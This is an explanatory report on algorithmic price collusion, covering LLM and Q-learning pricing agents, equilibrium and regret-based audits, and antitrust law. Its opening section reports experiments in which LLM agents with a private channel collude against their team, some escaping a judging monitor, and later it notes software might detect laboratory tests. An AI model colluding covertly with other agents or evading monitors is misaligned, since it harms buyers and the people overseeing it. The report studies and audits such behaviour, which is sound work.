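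In the main experiment, two agents received a private channel that the rest of the team could not read. In one version their instructions were purely cooperative, and in the other they were told to maximise the pair's joint reward. The researchers compared both versions with a team that had only a public channel, and repeated the experiment for 19 models.

| Change compared with a public channel only | Cooperative instructions | Instructed to favour the pair |
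|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose message score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude without being instructed to. The count of 11 gives little support for this. If a private channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more of 19 would still rise about a third of the time. The result for instructed pairs is much stronger, because 15 or more would rise by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. The private channel also gives the pair more opportunity to communicate, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate this from the effect of secrecy.

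The experiments show why an audit should look at both messages and actions. Some agents planned to collude in their messages but then chose actions that did not favour the coalition, while others gained an advantage without writing anything that the judging model flagged as suspicious. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, instead measure which concepts two agents' internal activations share more strongly with each other than with the rest of the team, using a benchmark where some agents have instructions to collude.

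### When learners and equilibria disagree

These experiments give examples of both ways an A-Nash check can mislead. The claim "no equilibrium is collusive" is false for any fixed number of sufficiently patient sellers who can see each other's prices. Yet five patient DeepSeek-R1 sellers priced only 3 per cent above the competitive level. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired Q-learners that had trained with different partners, the average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price. A verifier who required proof that no equilibrium is collusive would reject these markets because of equilibria their sellers did not reach.

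The opposite error, in which programs collude although no equilibrium is collusive, is more dangerous. Calvano and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak in which Q-learners chose how much to produce. Some of the programs had no memory and ignored the future, so their game had no collusive equilibrium. They still restricted output, and did so more than far-sighted programs with memory. An A-Nash proof that this market had no collusive equilibrium would have been correct but would not have protected buyers.

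Allowing for approximate equilibria does not solve this. In the pricing game, a tolerance of 17.5 per cent lets a seller earning 6 a round forgo up to 1.05. The strategy "High until someone goes Low, then Low for ever" then counts as an approximate equilibrium at δ = 0.19 and above, instead of 0.4 and above. This looser check would cover more of what learners do, but it would also report possible collusion in markets where fully rational sellers would always compete.

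Incentives still affect programs that never reach equilibrium. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Chica and colleagues penalised Q-learners for pricing above the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew, and large penalties nearly eliminated it. Researchers can therefore analyse payoffs to find a possible remedy, but they need an experiment to test whether the learners respond to it.

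### Proving where learning will end

A verifier could ignore equilibria and try to prove where a given learning rule leads, but for some rules and games this is impossible in general.

Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, study replicator dynamics as a learning rule for two players. Each player chooses action i with probability xᵢ, and this probability grows when the action earns more than the player's average:

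dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ ((Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax).

Here A is the payoff matrix, (Ax)ᵢ is the expected payoff of action i, and x·Ax is the average payoff. Both players have the same matrix and start with the same probabilities, so one equation describes both.

Andrade and colleagues prove that for some matrix A, this equation can simulate any computer program. The starting probabilities encode the program and its input, and the program halts exactly when the probabilities enter a certain region. The proof takes an earlier flow on a 17-dimensional sphere that simulates a universal computer and translates it into replicator dynamics without approximation. The halting problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can decide in general whether learning will reach a given region. Deciding whether learning gets close to an equilibrium is a problem of this kind.

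The theorem assumes continuous time, exact real numbers and a specially constructed game. Multiplicative weights is the version of this rule that runs in separate rounds, as real software does. Andrade and colleagues use it to simulate only computers with bounded resources, and they leave open whether the full result holds for it.

Even when it is undecidable where replicator dynamics will end up, a verifier can still bound the welfare of the long-run average outcome. Replicator dynamics has bounded total regret in every game, so the welfare bounds for smooth games still apply to that average.

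Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, study learning rules that are continuous and deterministic, and that determine the players' next strategies only from their current ones. They prove that in some games, no such rule has long-run behaviour that consists of exactly the Nash equilibria. From some starting points, the players must cycle, settle on strategies that are not an equilibrium, or move away from an equilibrium they had already reached.

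The example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. If the loop attracted every starting point and the players never left an equilibrium, learning would continuously shrink the space of all strategies, which has no hole, onto the loop, which has one. That is impossible, just as one cannot shrink a rubber disc onto its rim without tearing it.

A game whose equilibria form a loop is exceptional, since small changes in the payoffs usually leave only finitely many equilibria. Milionis and colleagues show that suitable rules exist for games without this kind of degeneracy, although constructing one takes exponential time unless Nash equilibria are easy to compute. They also extend the impossibility to approximate equilibria. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the extended result holds for tolerances up to about 0.09, and a game with randomly chosen payoffs has a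 positive probability of being one to which it applies.

The theorem does not cover every learning rule. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) points out that the rule "go directly to a fixed Nash equilibrium" reaches an equilibrium from every starting point in every game. This rule is exempt because it abandons all the other equilibria. The paper therefore looks for the real obstacle in computational complexity. Random rules are also exempt, and Milionis and colleagues cite one that almost certainly converges to approximate equilibria. Q-learning sellers experiment at random and store past results in their tables, so neither impossibility theorem applies to them directly.

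Researchers have proved convergence for several narrower classes:

- **One learner in a fixed environment.** Q-learning finds the best policy if it keeps trying every action in every state and gradually stops experimenting. The guarantee fails with two learners, because each one's environment changes as the other learns.
- **Zero-sum games.** Several rules converge to a Nash equilibrium, including fictitious play, in which each player responds to its opponent's average past behaviour. Some other rules with vanishing average regret keep cycling even here, although their averages converge.
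- **Potential games.** In these games, a single function of everyone's actions rises whenever a player switches to an action that pays it more. If players make such switches one at a time, they can never return to an earlier combination of actions. With finitely many combinations, they must stop, and they stop at an equilibrium. The road networks in Braess's paradox are an example.

A repeated market is not zero-sum, because both sellers gain when both charge High. Calvano and colleagues knew of no general convergence theorem for Q-learners in repeated games, so they had to check each session after it ended.

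### What simulation and proof can each establish

Simulations can reveal collusion that is not part of any equilibrium. They also work for language models, which have no usable finite description. A single session with high prices refutes the claim that the programs being tested never collude. If 1,000 independent sessions all end with competitive prices, a verifier can be 95 per cent confident that the probability of a collusive session is below 0.3 per cent.

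That confidence applies only to the conditions of the simulation. Changing one passage in a prompt shifted GPT-4's prices substantially. Results for Q-learners also depend on details of training. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, Q-learners with 100 possible prices instead of 15 still earned 70 per cent of the extra profit that full collusion would bring. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped training after two million rounds and found average prices only 24 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

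A simulation cannot show that no profitable deviation exists, because it tries only some of the possible deviations. A proof is easy for two Q-learners that have stopped learning, because there are only 225 states. A verifier can follow each state to its long-run prices and compute each seller's best deviation exactly.

The proof no longer applies once the sellers resume learning. Calvano and colleagues paired trained sellers with new partners and let them keep learning, but without random experimentation. Their extra profits fell from 85 to about 20 per cent of the monopoly gain, then recovered most of that loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

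## Auditing sellers one at a time

A regulator who tests a pricing policy only against a rival that always charges Low learns little about how the policy responds to other rivals. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose judging each seller against the rivals it actually had. The auditor checks whether the seller could have earned more at other prices, given what its rivals charged. Each seller can meet this standard whatever the others do.

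### Calibrated regret

Let pₜ be the price a seller charges in round t, and uₜ(p) the profit it would have made in that round at price p, with its rivals' prices unchanged. A replacement rule σ assigns a new price to each old one, such as "wherever you charged 0.66, charge 0.60, and leave the rest alone". The seller's calibrated regret over T rounds, also called swap regret, is

R = max over σ of (1/T) × Σₜ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)].

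Hartline and colleagues count a seller as non-collusive if its calibrated regret shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

Since Low always earns 2 more than High in the pricing game, the best rule replaces every High price, so

R = 2 × (share of rounds in which the seller charged High).

A seller with a regret below 0.1 has charged High in fewer than 5 per cent of rounds. Two sellers who play tit for tat and stay High each have a regret of 2 and fail the audit. Since a collusive round needs two High prices, a low regret for one seller is enough to keep such rounds below 5 per cent, but it does not establish φ, which allows no collusive rounds.

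The calculation is this simple only because Low earns more whichever price the rival charges, so the rival's behaviour can be ignored. In most markets, a seller's best price rises with its rival's. A seller can then charge well above the competitive level without regret if its rival also prices high, so its own result is weaker evidence about the market.

The standard is also stricter than equilibrium. Two tit-for-tat sellers fail it even in equilibrium, because calibrated regret does not account for how rivals would react later. Hartline and colleagues regard such equilibria as collusive. Prices that are too low also cause regret, so a seller that charges low prices now to win loyal customers could fail.

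### Why one fixed alternative is not enough

A weaker measure, external regret, compares the seller's profit only with what the best single price would have earned. The two measures agree in the pricing game but can differ when a seller has private information.

In an example from the 2024 paper, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's values for the two products are random numbers between 0 and 1. The equilibrium prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, while seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 has no external regret. No single price would have earned it more, because it would have lost the benefit of charging the two groups differently. But its calibrated regret is positive, because lowering only the 0.66 price to 0.60 would have raised its profit.

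A test of external regret can fail to detect high prices even without private information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, construct a market in which one seller leads a rival that uses a common type of learning rule into high prices for a fixed share of all rounds. Both sellers profit, and both have vanishing external regret. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, prove that sellers with vanishing external regret can reach arbitrarily high prices in a market where every buyer must buy from one of them.

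### When every seller passes

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1997 that if every seller's calibrated regret tends to zero, the sellers' joint record of prices approaches the set of correlated equilibria of the one-round game. Auditors can therefore combine the results for single sellers into a conclusion about their joint behavior, which they cannot do with results from tests against an always-Low rival.

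The remaining step is to show that all correlated equilibria of the one-round game are competitive. This problem is much smaller than A-Nash for the repeated game, and a linear program can solve it if the list of prices is short.

Nisan and Zerah prove a result for two sellers facing the kind of demand that Calvano and colleagues used in their experiments. If neighbouring prices on the list are at most ε apart, sellers with vanishing calibrated regret end up within 2ε of the competitive price in almost every round. The proof eliminates prices in stages. Such sellers eventually stop using any price that earns less than some alternative no matter what the rival charges. Once those prices are gone, others become inferior in the same way, until only prices near the competitive level are left. Q-learning sellers can avoid this elimination because they also count future profits, so they may keep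 a price that earns less today.

### Estimating sales that never happened

To compute regret, an auditor needs to know how much a seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. In each round of the 2024 test, the seller's software logs the probability it gave to each price, the price it drew, and the quantity sold. The auditor does not need source code, a model of demand, or data from rivals.

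Suppose the software charges 0.60 with probability 0.1 and sells 0.4 units when it does. The auditor divides 0.4 by 0.1, records sales of 4 for each round at that price, and records 0 for every other round. Ten rounds produce one 4 and nine zeros on average, so the mean is 0.4, which is the correct figure.

The auditor also has to allow for not knowing the seller's cost. It computes the regret for every cost in a plausible range, takes the lowest result and adds a margin for sampling error. The seller passes if the total is at most 2r, where r is the target regret. Let k be the number of prices, p̄ the highest price, π the smallest probability that the software ever gives to a price, and α the accepted chance of error. The number of rounds required is

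T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (k p̄/r)² × (1/π + 1)².

According to the theorem, a seller that has experimented enough and whose true regret is at most r passes with probability at least 1 − α. A seller whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost fails with probability at least 1 − α.

The number of rounds required is enormous. With ten prices up to 1, a target of 0.05, a 5 per cent chance of error, and software that picks a price at random in one round out of 40, the formula gives about 107 billion rounds, or 3,400 years at one price per second. More experimentation would shorten this, but random prices themselves cause regret. The test does need data on this scale, because its pass rule includes the margin for error, and with less than a quarter of that data even a perfectly competitive seller fails. Hartline and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the requirement is large and recommend the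 method for online markets with very frequent sales. Whether a better test could work with far less data is an open question.

### Untried prices and unknown costs

The 2024 test works only if the software gives every price some probability in every round. Real sellers may have reasons to avoid some prices, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00. The 2025 version therefore computes a pessimistic regret, the highest regret consistent with the data. Demand cannot rise with price, so the auditor assumes that the seller would have sold as much at an untried price as at the nearest lower price it did use. If the seller used no lower price, the auditor assumes the maximum possible sales.

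This puts the burden of proof on the seller. Suppose a seller charges 0.60 in every round and sells to half the buyers, and the highest allowed price is 0.95. The auditor has to assume that half the buyers would also have bought at 0.95, which gives a regret of at least 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 whatever the seller's cost. To pass, the seller needs to try some higher prices and show that fewer buyers accept them. Hartline and colleagues prove that no test is more lenient than theirs if it reliably fails sellers whose regret does not vanish.

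They also ran 100 simulations, each a million rounds long, of two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 and 19 possible prices. Most runs ended with prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, a regulator who knew the cost would flag this seller, but one who thought the cost might be 0.3 would not.

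Those figures leave out the margin for error. With so little experimentation, the margin is well over 100 after a million rounds, although no seller can earn even 1 in a round. Every seller in this simulation would have failed the full test for lack of data. The simulation still shows the effect of unknown costs, because the same pattern appeared when the researchers computed regret exactly from the known demand.

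The pricing game has the same problem. Sellers who charge High have no regret if charging Low would cost them an extra 3, so a regulator who cannot rule out that cost must pass two sellers who collude in every round. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating the market to narrow the range of possible costs, and requiring pricing software to log the cost its user enters.

### What an audit guarantees

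A regulator could instead write a formal specification that excludes collusive behaviour and ban any software whose seller cannot prove that it complies. Hartline and colleagues list this as one option. If the model is right, such a proof would also cover future rounds and rivals that do not exist yet. But the regulator would still need a specification that a single program can satisfy.

An audit supports weaker claims but uses data from the real market. That makes an audit harder to cheat than a laboratory test, which software might detect, as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests. The audit still assumes that the seller's cost stays fixed and that the software drew its prices with the probabilities it logged.

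Passing an audit covers only one seller's past rounds, against the rivals and buyers it had at the time. If a rival changes its software the next day, the result may not hold for later rounds. At 95 per cent confidence, as many as 50 out of 1,000 sellers with clearly excessive regret could be expected to pass.

The verdict does not cover the whole program. Suppose a program flips a coin when it starts and then follows either a collusive or a competitive policy forever. The auditor sees only the policy that ran. Hartline and colleagues prove that no test of the logged data can reliably estimate the program's regret over both outcomes. A verifier with access to the code could find the collusive branch immediately.

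### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) poses the most serious challenge to the regret approach. It gives an example in which prices stay above the competitive level even though no seller threatens to punish price cuts and none fails to maximise profit. Economists usually hold that one or the other is needed to keep prices that high.

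Two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to produce. In each round, a buyer who will pay up to 1 buys from the cheaper seller, so the competitive price is close to zero. The first seller uses a learning rule with vanishing calibrated regret. The second draws its price from a fixed distribution in every round, regardless of what has happened, so it cannot threaten the first.

A version with continuous prices shows why this keeps prices high. Suppose that, for every x between 1/e (about 0.37) and 1, the second seller's price is at least x with probability 1/(ex). If the learner charges x, it makes a sale with that probability, so it earns x × 1/(ex) = 1/e on average. This is the same for every x in the range, and a tiny change to the distribution is enough to make a price just below 1 the most profitable. The learner settles there. The second seller is then usually the cheaper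 one, and its average earnings also come to

∫ x × 1/(ex²) dx = 1/e, taken from x = 1/e to x = 1.

Buyers pay 2/e on average, or about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found approximately this value when they computed the best distributions for games with up to 200 price levels. They also proved a more general result for any learner with vanishing external regret. If the second seller does at least as well as it would by pricing at random, the average price stays above a fixed fraction of the monopoly price, however finely the prices are divided. The proof guarantees only a very small fraction.

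Neither seller in the example has a reason to change its software. The paper proves that the two algorithms form an approximate equilibrium, in which the amount either seller could gain per round by switching to any other algorithm, including one with threats, shrinks to zero. If the second seller undercut the learner in every round, the learner would soon lower its own price. The learner's ordinary adjustment therefore discourages price cuts much as a punishment would, although nobody programmed one.

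The learner would pass a regret audit, since its calibrated regret vanishes by design. The second seller would fail badly. It earned 0.37 a round, but given the learner's prices, it could have earned almost 1 by always charging slightly less than the learner, so its regret is about 0.63. Hartline and colleagues reply that the auditor would catch the seller responsible. Hartline (2026) goes further in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, arguing that a seller that commits itself to high prices is not behaving competitively, whether or not anyone would call it collusion, and that an auditor cannot distinguish it from a seller that prices high out of ignorance. On this view, a rival that responds as well as it can is competitive.

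The reply is sound if the regulator audits every seller and acts on every failure. If it audits only some sellers, buyers can pay 0.74 in a market where each audited seller has passed. The regulator would also have to penalise the second seller for a policy that ignores its rivals and maximises its long-run profit. That policy would not count as collusion under a law that defines collusion by agreements or threats.

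### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu, first released in 2020. Pricing software became widely available to the stations around 2017, but there is no record of which stations adopted it. The researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. Adopters may also differ from other stations, so the researchers used decisions by each brand's headquarters to isolate the effect of the software.

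In the 2020 version, adoption raised profit margins by 9 per cent on average, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted, and rose by 28 per cent when both did. Better demand prediction alone is unlikely to explain this, because stations without competitors would also have gained from it.

The data do not reveal how the software kept margins high. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, or they may never have learned that undercutting was profitable. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) describes another possibility, that software which reacts to rivals' prices and is rarely updated commits its owner to those reactions. Stations that bought from the same supplier may also have received similar recommendations. A regret audit could show whether each station was passing up immediate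 profit, though the auditor would need sales volumes and costs as well as prices. The audit would still not distinguish all of these causes.

### Agreement, conduct or outcome

US antitrust law mostly tests for agreement. Hartline and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, under the prevailing reading of the Sherman Act, sellers are liable only if they have expressly agreed on prices. The Supreme Court said in 1993 that tacit collusion is "not in itself unlawful". Courts can infer a conspiracy from parallel prices, but only with further evidence that the firms did not act independently.

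Judge Stephen Breyer gave a practical reason for this in 1988, arguing that a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its rivals will react when it sets prices. A regret standard would give courts an order they could enforce, requiring the firm to choose the most profitable price given what its rivals are charging now.

Software that several competitors share fits the existing test better, because the supplier connects them. In 2024 the Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents, alleging that landlords used it to share confidential information and align their rents. San Francisco went further that year and banned automated rent-setting. The ban is a test of conduct, because using the software breaks the rule whether or not the landlords agreed on anything or rents rose.

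*The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) cites a New York law on rents and a California law, both enacted in 2025, and a Senate bill introduced in January of that year. It describes these measures as attempts to ban pricing algorithms or the exchange of information between such algorithms. A regret audit would make liability depend on the outcome, which none of these measures does. Regulators do examine outcomes in some markets, but they use them to find leads. Idowu and colleagues report that authorities screen electricity and procurement bids for suspicious patterns, which then prompt a fuller investigation.

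The 2026 paper argues that a general ban on information exchange would also restrict competitive software. In its simplified example, one action yields ½ in each round of the first half of a game and −1 in each round of the second half. Another yields −1 and then 1, and a third always yields 0. No fixed action earns more than 0 in total, but a player that avoids calibrated regret must earn at least ¼ a round on average, by changing its action when the payoffs change. Its actions therefore reflect useful information about its surroundings, even though nobody sent it a message. Hartline and colleagues prove that in some games the same happens between two learning programs.

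This is a good argument against a law that forbids programs to learn anything useful from each other's behaviour. It is a weaker argument against a ban on pooling competitors' confidential data, because a program can adjust to the market without seeing its rivals' private records. The authors recommend closer scrutiny of shared suppliers and of services that combine such data, alongside statistical tests like their own.
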